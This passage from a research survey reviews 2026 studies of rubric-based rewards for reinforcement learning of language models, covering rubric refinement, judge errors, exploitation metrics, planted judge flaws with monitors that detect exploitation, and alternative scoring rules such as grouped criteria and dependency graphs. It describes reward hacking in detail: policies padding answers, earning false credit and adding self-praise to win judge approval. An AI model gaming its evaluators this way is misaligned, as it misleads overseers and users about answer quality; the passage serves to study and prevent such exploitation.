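Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a first rubric from the prompt alone. They used it to score answers from 16 leading models, took the top two, and asked GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric so that it distinguished between those two answers. Then they repeated this with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, among other additions, and the answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

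They used the rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base, with GPT-4.1-mini checking responses against the criteria. The table gives the results for medicine. A win means that GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's response to one from Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size.

| Reward used in training | Wins | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.8% | 0.172 |
| Preference reward model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
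| Rubric from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined with four pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Rubric refined with four more varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The plain rubric did worse than an ordinary reward model, so splitting quality into criteria gave no advantage by itself. Refining the rubric with one pair almost closed the gap in wins, and refining it with four pairs put it ahead on both measures. Refining plain rubrics with four more varied pairs also raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 31.3% to 39.7% on one set of general prompts.

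The comparison with the reward model is uneven. An 8-billion-parameter model learned preferences from about 5,000 pairs of answers, while GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics. GPT-4.1 also labelled those pairs, wrote the rubrics and judged the wins. The team used one model for all three tasks so that disagreements between models wouldn't affect the results, but the win rate therefore partly measures how well each reward conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent measure. Adding answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the reward model's training data raised its win rate to 30.7% but left its HealthBench score unchanged, which supports the worry that the reward model learns style.

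Refinement also made the rubrics more accurate at comparing two good answers, which is where accuracy matters according to the theory. Their agreement with GPT-4.1 on these pairs rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, with ties counted as errors. Rubrics refined with less varied answers agreed slightly more often, at 49.2%, but produced a slightly weaker policy, so the theory doesn't fully explain the results.

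In longer training runs in medicine and finance, policies trained on plain rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early, and then their win rates and benchmark scores fell quickly. Policies trained on rubrics refined with four varied pairs declined much later. This refinement therefore delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. These runs compared rubrics only with other rubrics, so they can't show whether a preference reward model would have failed sooner.

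### When the judge is wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the most detailed study of how policies exploit rubrics. Like the two papers above, it comes from Scale AI, and it shares some of their authors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

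The reference score came from a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. The panel applied the same rubrics, so any gap between the two scores came from the judges. On a sample of answers from the starting model, the strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel is an imperfect reference. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement with the experts, compared with about 75 for GPT-4o-mini.

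To measure exploitation, the team looked only at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to the training judge:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt, and $w$ is the criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 training steps earlier. $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. If the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects only the second, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The measure probably understates the problem, because a credit doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member accepts it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar measure but includes old credits as well as new ones.

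With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The first measurements came early in training, so they probably reflect the judges' ordinary mistakes more than anything the policy had learned. Part of the later rise could have come from the policy running out of criteria it could actually meet.

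The other measures are evidence of exploitation, though. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the same policy went from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper says a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak judge showed a similar rise in exploitation, so using a larger policy did not prevent it.

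The study sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three types. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by naming a drug without the required dose. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer never stated, such as a reason that a reader might infer. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a related claim, or text merely on the right topic, as the specific claim required.

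The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The policies seem to have increasingly produced the kinds of answers that judges generally overrate, rather than exploiting weaknesses specific to each judge. About a third of the errors involved criteria that joined two requirements, so splitting such criteria would probably help. Zhang and colleagues already instructed GPT-4.1 not to write such criteria in its rubrics.

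### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Since running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper sign of trouble. They added the rubric to the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each prompt, and measured how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\,\big]$$

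Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, and the team calls $\Delta$ the self-internalization gap. If $\ell$ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. A gap close to zero means that the policy already writes much the same without the rubric as with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score gave no reason to stop. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

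In medicine, the starting model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was given the rubric. That is about twice the highest score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric. The starting model could already write answers that met the criteria, so training mainly had to teach it which points a rubric was likely to require.

### When the rubric is incomplete

The self-internalization gap measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end of training. Yet when Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the final medical policy with the original model on 500 prompts, the panel preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

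The panel also rated the answers without rubrics on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is the rubrics' weighting. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the penalising criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average answer length rose from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

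Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of criteria met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from the extra length. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are only correlations. They did not retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding errors, which would have tested the explanation directly.

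The decline may look larger than it was because the judges were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, fully accurate one, and because the accuracy scale counted errors instead of measuring their rate. No people compared the answers. Even so, all three judges' scores showed the same pattern, and the answers had nearly tripled in length.

Using a strong judge instead of the weak one cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine, and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without rubrics.

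The decline was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's better-balanced criteria, which put 22.5% of the weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. But that balance can't explain the smaller decline, because the criteria played no part in training this policy or in the ratings made without rubrics.

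In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find such gaps before training. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name. In another, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without specifying the correct one, so a wrong definition passes.

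The convergence example shows that judge error can be hard to distinguish from an incomplete rubric. A judge that accepts the wrong definition has made a mathematical mistake, but it has arguably applied the criterion as written.

Over nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. But accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicts what happens in training, as Raychev and colleagues found with judges. Yang and colleagues also report the best results after reinforcement learning in 13 of 15 settings, which is more useful evidence. *CARE* (2026) argues that any rubric fixed before training stays vulnerable to exploits that emerge later, which is a reason to change rubrics during training.

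### How soon does a policy find a flaw?

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's flaws or exactly when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the flaws themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores answers against the rubric and another looks for a single irrelevant feature:

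$$\text{training reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not. The rubric score alone is the reference. The team tried four features: particular words, warm closing remarks, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct.

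They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature exceeded their respective thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. By this test, the policy exploited the planted flaw in six of the eight settings.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark after training |
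|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On each task, exploitation began sooner for features with a higher ratio. Wang and colleagues suggest that as ordinary training makes good answers more common, it also makes such features more common, so the policy discovers the bonus earlier. With only three features per task, the pattern could be a coincidence, though it also held when they changed the size of the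 bonus.

The benchmarks were HealthBench for the first task and IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the second. Training on the rubric score alone gave 47.4 and 33.3, and every exploited flaw lowered performance below those scores. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most harm, leaving both policies below the starting model's scores of 42.8 and 31.7. A flaw that seems harmless in a short run may therefore do serious harm in a longer one.

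In the two settings without exploitation, the policy may have produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. The three-part format also spread slowly after the policy discovered it. When asked directly for this format, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The bonus in CHERRL doesn't depend on any criterion, whereas a real judge's bias usually changes its verdicts on particular criteria. The experiments therefore show how quickly a policy can find a flaw, but not how many flaws rubrics have. They also tested ways of detecting exploitation. An agent that could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the separate rubric score, identified when exploitation began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each checkpoint separately missed three of the six cases.

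### Why do the results seem to conflict?

Part of the conflict comes from using HealthBench to measure quality. Like the rubrics used in training, HealthBench gives most of its weight (76.1%) to content that should be present. On HealthBench prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge policy improved its score from 0.21 to 0.31, but its overall rating without rubrics fell. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report could hide a similar decline.

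Zhang and colleagues' win rates are stronger evidence, because GPT-4.1 compared the answers without seeing the rubrics. But they told it to ignore length, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to rate conciseness and to penalise long answers with errors. The same long, thorough answer could win under one set of instructions and lose under the other.

The studies also started from different models. Gunjal and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues used a finished chat model that already scored well for relevance and conciseness. A rubric that rewards more content may help a model that leaves out a lot but harm one whose answers are already adequate. No one has tested this by training both kinds of model on the same rubrics.

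None of these studies measured whether rubrics resist exploitation better than a single score. Mahmoud and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on a single score for comparison. Zhang and colleagues did, but not in the long runs where exploitation appeared. Gunjal and colleagues came closest, using the same judge and starting model with and without a rubric. However, they compared the policies' benchmark scores and did not track a reference score against the reward during training.

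## Can easy criteria make up for a missed essential one?

Suppose a medical rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which requires sending the patient to hospital. An answer that meets only the other nine earns 0.9 under a weighted sum, although it gets the most important decision wrong. If the criteria form two groups of five, and each group earns credit only when all five are met, the same answer earns 0.5.

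*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that letting easy criteria make up for a missed essential one can make a policy's answers worse, even when the criteria are sound. It proposes ProRubric, which sorts a rubric's criteria into a few all-or-nothing groups. The experiments show that adding up separate verdicts on the criteria causes much of the decline, but they don't show that all-or-nothing groups are the best replacement.

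### Why a sum favours easy criteria

When a reward sums the scores for its criteria, meeting a criterion adds the same amount however hard it is. Deciding whether a patient needs to go to hospital takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while reminding the patient to drink water takes almost none. If both criteria have the same weight, the policy gets no extra reward for learning the harder one.

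Grouping changes what each criterion pays. Let $p_i$ be the chance that an answer meets criterion $i$, and assume that the criteria hold independently of one another. The gain in expected reward as $p_i$ rises is then

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of the criterion's group, and the product covers the other criteria in that group. A criterion therefore adds reward only in proportion to the probability that the other criteria in its group are all met.

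In the example above, suppose the policy makes the right hospital decision 20% of the time and meets each of the other four criteria in that group 90% of the time. Under a sum, expected reward rises by 0.1 per unit increase in the probability of meeting any of the five criteria. Under grouping, that rate is 0.33 for the hospital decision and 0.07 for each easy criterion, so the policy gains most by improving the decision.

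This argument concerns what the reward favours, and it doesn't prove that training will find it. Li and colleagues supply a proof for a simplified case with one hard reward and one easy one. The policy chooses between two behaviours. The first always earns the easy reward, and also earns the hard one with probability $\eta$. The second earns both with probability $\eta$, and otherwise earns the hard reward alone with probability $\rho$. If one reward alone is worth 1 point, the first behaviour's average lead is

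$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

With $\eta$ at 0.1 and $\rho$ at 0.9, the second behaviour earns the hard reward 91% of the time, yet the first still scores 0.09 points higher. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO eventually always chooses the first behaviour, wherever it starts. The same holds for any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. But their policy has to choose between the two behaviours, whereas a medical answer can include both the right decision and a lot of easy advice.

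### Higher coverage, worse answers

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both already finished chat models, on medical prompts whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each. They repeated each main run with three random seeds. Another model, Doubao-mini, judged the answers during training.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the trained policies two scores. *Coverage* is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each question, which resemble those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

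| Reward used in training | Coverage, 4B | Appropriateness, 4B | Coverage, 8B | Appropriateness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 31.4 | 62.5 |
| Sum of separate verdicts | 32.1 | 26.0 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 45.8 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by about 5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. ProRubric did better on both measures, but its appropriateness was still well below the original model's. In a repeat of the 4B runs with regular checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps when training on the sum, and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric it was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end, so grouping slowed the decline.

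One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that a referral should not be too wordy or indirect. The ProRubric policy replied with 5,277 characters and met both.

As this example suggests, the trained policy often buried the key decision under other material rather than leaving it out. This is a weaker form of compensation than in the hospital example, because the answer still contains the essential point, even though it no longer serves the patient well.

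Judge models also compared the answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original 4B model to the policy trained on the sum in 65.7% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 93.6%. The two judges disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model to it in only 33.1% of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 80.2%. When both trained policies had to answer within 2,048 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in 83% of decided pairs.

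No clinicians scored the trained policies. On answers that physicians had already marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the physicians was 0.62 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 compared with the average physician's 0.57. The appropriateness scores are therefore reasonable for comparing policies, but they don't establish how safe the advice was.

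### Were the separate verdicts to blame?

The policy trained on the sum wrote answers about four times as long as the original model's, so length is an obvious possible cause of the loss in appropriateness. Halving the response limit during training made the answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. ProRubric's answers were longer than these shortened ones and scored about ten points higher. But at 6,800 characters, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so length may explain some of the loss.

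Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help either. The team tripled their weights, gave no weight to duplicates or formatting, and penalised needless tests. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3. In the ten-criterion example, an answer that missed the hospital decision would still score 0.75 if that criterion's weight were tripled.

A different judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave lower scores but a similar ranking. For appropriateness, the original model scored 33.7, the policy trained on the sum scored 14.4 and the ProRubric policy scored 20.3.

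The training prompts alone were not the cause. When the team fine-tuned the 4B model to imitate the dataset's answers, without reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Imitation therefore did better than ProRubric on this task, but it averaged lower over seven benchmarks (45.0 compared with 46.9). With the 8B model, it also cut the score on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, by 12 points. The dataset's answers were the best of six by rubric score, so the two methods differed in more than the use of a reward.

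A KL penalty gave mixed results:

| KL weight | Sum: coverage | Sum: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.1 | 26.0 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| 0.005 | 28.8 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 36.9 |
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| 0.04 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 |

The paper concludes that a penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the policy from learning, which fits the runs with the sum. But with ProRubric, a penalty weight of 0.01 kept nearly half of the gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness, a trade-off many developers would prefer to the result without a penalty. At the highest weight, ProRubric's lead in appropriateness was 4.3 points, short of the 5 the team had predicted.

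### One verdict for several criteria

The most informative controls kept the rubric's wording and changed only how the judge reported its verdicts. In one, the judge gave a single verdict on each of ProRubric's groups, using the original criteria. In another, it gave one score from 1 to 10 for the whole list, the method that Gunjal and colleagues had found worked best overall. The table also includes variants of ProRubric, all with the 4B model.

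| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, one verdict per group | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 |

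Grouping the criteria without changing them recovered about a third of the 28 points lost when each was judged separately and the results were summed. Scoring the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Coarser judgments of the same criteria therefore made a better reward than separate ones.

But in medicine, ProRubric did no better than giving one score for the whole list, and with the 8B model it did slightly worse, scoring 45.8 against 47.6. Partial credit also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The paper therefore doesn't claim that strict grouping is the better rule. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

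To see what raised each reward, the team edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Sum | Original criteria in groups | One score for the list | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
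| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Mentioning things raised the sum a lot and the other rewards much less. The single score also fell when an answer recommended a needless test, even though no criterion forbade it. A judge that gives one score can apparently penalize faults that the criteria don't cover, which isn't possible with separate yes-or-no verdicts.

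None of the rewards fell much when the key advice was deleted. Grouping the original criteria made no difference, although it was meant to fix this problem. This is probably because many of the groups had already failed for other reasons, so deleting the advice couldn't lower their scores any further.

The same problem can leave a policy with nothing to learn from. If an answer has a 90% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it meets every criterion in a group of five 59% of the time, but in a group of thirty only 4% of the time. With eight answers per prompt, there is a 71% chance that none meets all thirty, in which case all eight get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. When the team put all the criteria in one group, about two-thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, and coverage was lower than with several groups.

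### Should a judge consider criteria one at a time?

These results seem to conflict with the usual advice to judge each criterion separately. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, recommends separate judgements because they stop an answer's strength on one criterion from influencing the judgements on others, and because they show which criteria a judge applies unreliably. In *RubricEval* (2026), two judges that reasoned before answering reached balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 82.2% when they checked each criterion in a separate call, compared with 69.9% and 70.4% when they checked the whole list in one pass.

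This advantage does not appear in every study. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), six hand-written checks passed 95.8% of correct reports when written as a checklist and 97.9% when written as one paragraph. Both versions caught every flawed report. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language-model judges both ways on nine sets of human-marked answers, and the choice did not change their main conclusions.

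In the medical experiments, though, the judge always read the whole list of criteria. It returned a verdict on every criterion for the summed score and fewer verdicts for the alternatives. The improvement therefore came from the form of the verdict, and these experiments can't show whether a separate call for each criterion would have helped or hurt.

A rule for combining criteria can also work well for scoring fixed answers but badly for training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared several ways of weighting and combining the same criteria and verdicts. None was consistently better for evaluation, but training can magnify small differences between rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that rubrics make judges more accurate on ordinary answers but less accurate on adversarial ones. Answers from a policy that has learned to exploit a reward probably resemble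 the adversarial ones.

The list of criteria is still useful. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, three judges given no criteria passed between 75% and 100% of reports with a missing finding, because they weren't told to check for completeness. A judge that gives one score for the whole list still sees the criteria, but developers can't see which criterion an answer failed. Gunjal and colleagues note that fixed weights are easier to interpret, though they can be brittle.

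### What failure clauses add

ProRubric also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description ending with a *failure clause*, which names a flaw that makes an answer fail the group, whatever else it contains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the descriptions once, before training. Having another model write them changed the appropriateness score by less than two points.

One prompt came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups:

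| Group | Weight | The group fails if the answer, for example, ... |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out scans of both painful areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

Adding more material can offset a deduction in a summed score, but nothing else in the group can offset a failure clause. These clauses probably explain why ProRubric penalised needless tests more than grouping alone did. Their effect on the trained policy was modest. Removing sentences that stated a failure condition lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference within the spread between runs, though some less explicit failure conditions remained.

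Points from one group can still make up for points lost in another. An answer that presents the accident as non-urgent loses the first group's points but can earn 174 of the 233 points from the other three, for a reward of 0.75. Adding material that completes another group therefore raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers were about three times as long as the original model's.

ProRubric changes how the scores combine, but its failure clauses also change what the rubric asks for. Another experiment suggests that requirements missing from the rubric matter a great deal. The team added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It had the average weight of a ProRubric group. Even when scores were summed, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. It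 also raised the figure for ProRubric to 43.1 and the figure for a single score covering the whole list to 44.1.

The new criterion covers much the same things as the physicians' criteria, so the paper leaves it out of ProRubric. But the result also supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that such declines come from incomplete rubrics. Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss, since none of these versions reached the original model's 54.1.

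### Why medicine suffered most

The team also trained policies for science, general dialogue and writing. So that the subjects could be compared, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 prompts in each on the same four qualities: addressing the main request, suiting the user, avoiding needless material, and separating facts from uncertainty. The table shows the change in score from the original 4B model, and how much two kinds of edit to that model's answers added to the sum.

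| Subject | Change with sum | Change with ProRubric | Payment for naming an item | Payment for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a policy could gain reward either by naming things or by adding correct but unrequested material. Naming things rarely helped in science because the criteria required specific work, such as deriving an energy threshold. The policy had to add real content, which made its answers more complete but less focused. In blind comparisons that produced a winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always chose these longer science answers, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose the original model's answers 90.3% of the time. Whether the longer answers were worse therefore depends on how much a reader values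 completeness.

Grouping alone also helped less in science. Changing only the verdicts and keeping the criteria's wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers that aim for broad coverage, ProRubric scored slightly below the sum.

The explanation doesn't fit writing, where the summed score also rewarded extra material but answers improved. The paper doesn't resolve this. The rubrics also differed by subject. Science prompts had about 7.5 criteria each, some with negative weights, while prompts in the other subjects had around 30. Four subjects are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

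### Other ways to protect essential criteria

Grouping treats all the criteria in a group alike. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, instead record which criteria depend on others. An answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence, for instance, if its facts are wrong. Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw up these dependencies for each rubric, then reduces a criterion's score when the criteria it depends on are in doubt:

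$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, the product covers each criterion $j$ that $i$ depends on, and $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score for $j$. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit for $i$ that remains if $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if $i$ applies only when $j$ holds. If an answer scores 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite, its credit for evidence falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

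Lv and colleagues trained two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on medical, writing and legal questions.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| All credit lost if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Random dependencies gave no benefit, so it matters which dependencies the graph contains. Writing the dependencies into the criteria and adding up the verdicts as usual gave about half of GEAR's gain. In a blind evaluation of 250 pairs of answers, annotators preferred answers from the model trained with GEAR to those from the model trained on a plain sum in 72.9% of decided cases.

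The strict rule did worse than a plain sum here, but all-or-nothing groups did better than a plain sum in the ProRubric experiments. This may be because ProRubric's judge makes one decision about the whole group, while the strict rule relied on separate verdicts. One mistake by the judge could then cancel credit for several other criteria. In cases labelled by people, the strict rule kept only 23% of the credit that answers deserved, compared with 65% for GEAR. The measures also differ. All three of Lv and colleagues' benchmarks score answers against rubrics, and in the ProRubric experiments coverage rose even as appropriateness collapsed. GEAR has not been tested on held-out criteria like the physicians'.

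GEAR also relies on finding the right dependencies. Human annotators accepted 91.7% of 180 sampled dependencies but did not check how many the graphs had missed.

Several other designs from 2026 use a gate, which reduces or removes the reward when an essential criterion fails:

- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give no reward if any essential criterion fails or if two or more are only partly met. Additional criteria refine the score of the answers that remain. With a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model, their full method beat training on final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but they did not test the gate separately.
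- *CARE* gives no reward to an answer that breaks any criterion written to block an exploit.
- *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, penalises a whole dimension when the agent breaks a strict rule within it. It still adds up the dimensions, so the others can compensate.
- *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) multiplies the rest of the score by a gate that falls towards zero as any minimum requirement fails. The gate is smoothed because a strict one made the calculation unstable near zero.

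Direct tests of gates give conflicting results. *FACES* (2026) compared four ways of combining the same scores for emotional support conversations. When a weighted sum ranked the candidates, 2.4% of the top quarter had a critical failure, compared with none under a gate, a geometric mean or a rule based on the largest shortfall. The comparison only ranked existing answers and did not train a policy. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a reasoning step with a low score for logic or factual accuracy received only that low score, whatever its other qualities. This gate had no measurable effect on training, but it applied only to the step scores, and the final answer's score had three times the weight of their average.

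Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. They treat the verdicts as evidence of an answer's underlying quality, and give more weight to criteria that better distinguish good answers from poor ones. Qwen3.5-4B trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than with ordinary GRPO across four sets of rubrics. But in the standard form of the statistical model they use, the estimated quality depends on a weighted sum of the verdicts, with weights learned from data, so enough easy criteria can still make up for a missed essential one.

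## Can components be changed or capped during training to limit exploitation?

A fixed reward gives the policy time to find its flaws, so some developers change the reward during training. Gradually removing process rewards, for example, helped agents that edit film trailers. Other methods lower a component's weight once the component stops tracking quality, randomly omit criteria at each step, or rewrite criteria that are too easy to satisfy. Developers can also test a rubric against bad answers before training. These methods have slowed the decline in quality or raised benchmark scores, but no experiment on a current model has shown that any of them prevents exploitation.

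### Holding each component at its peak

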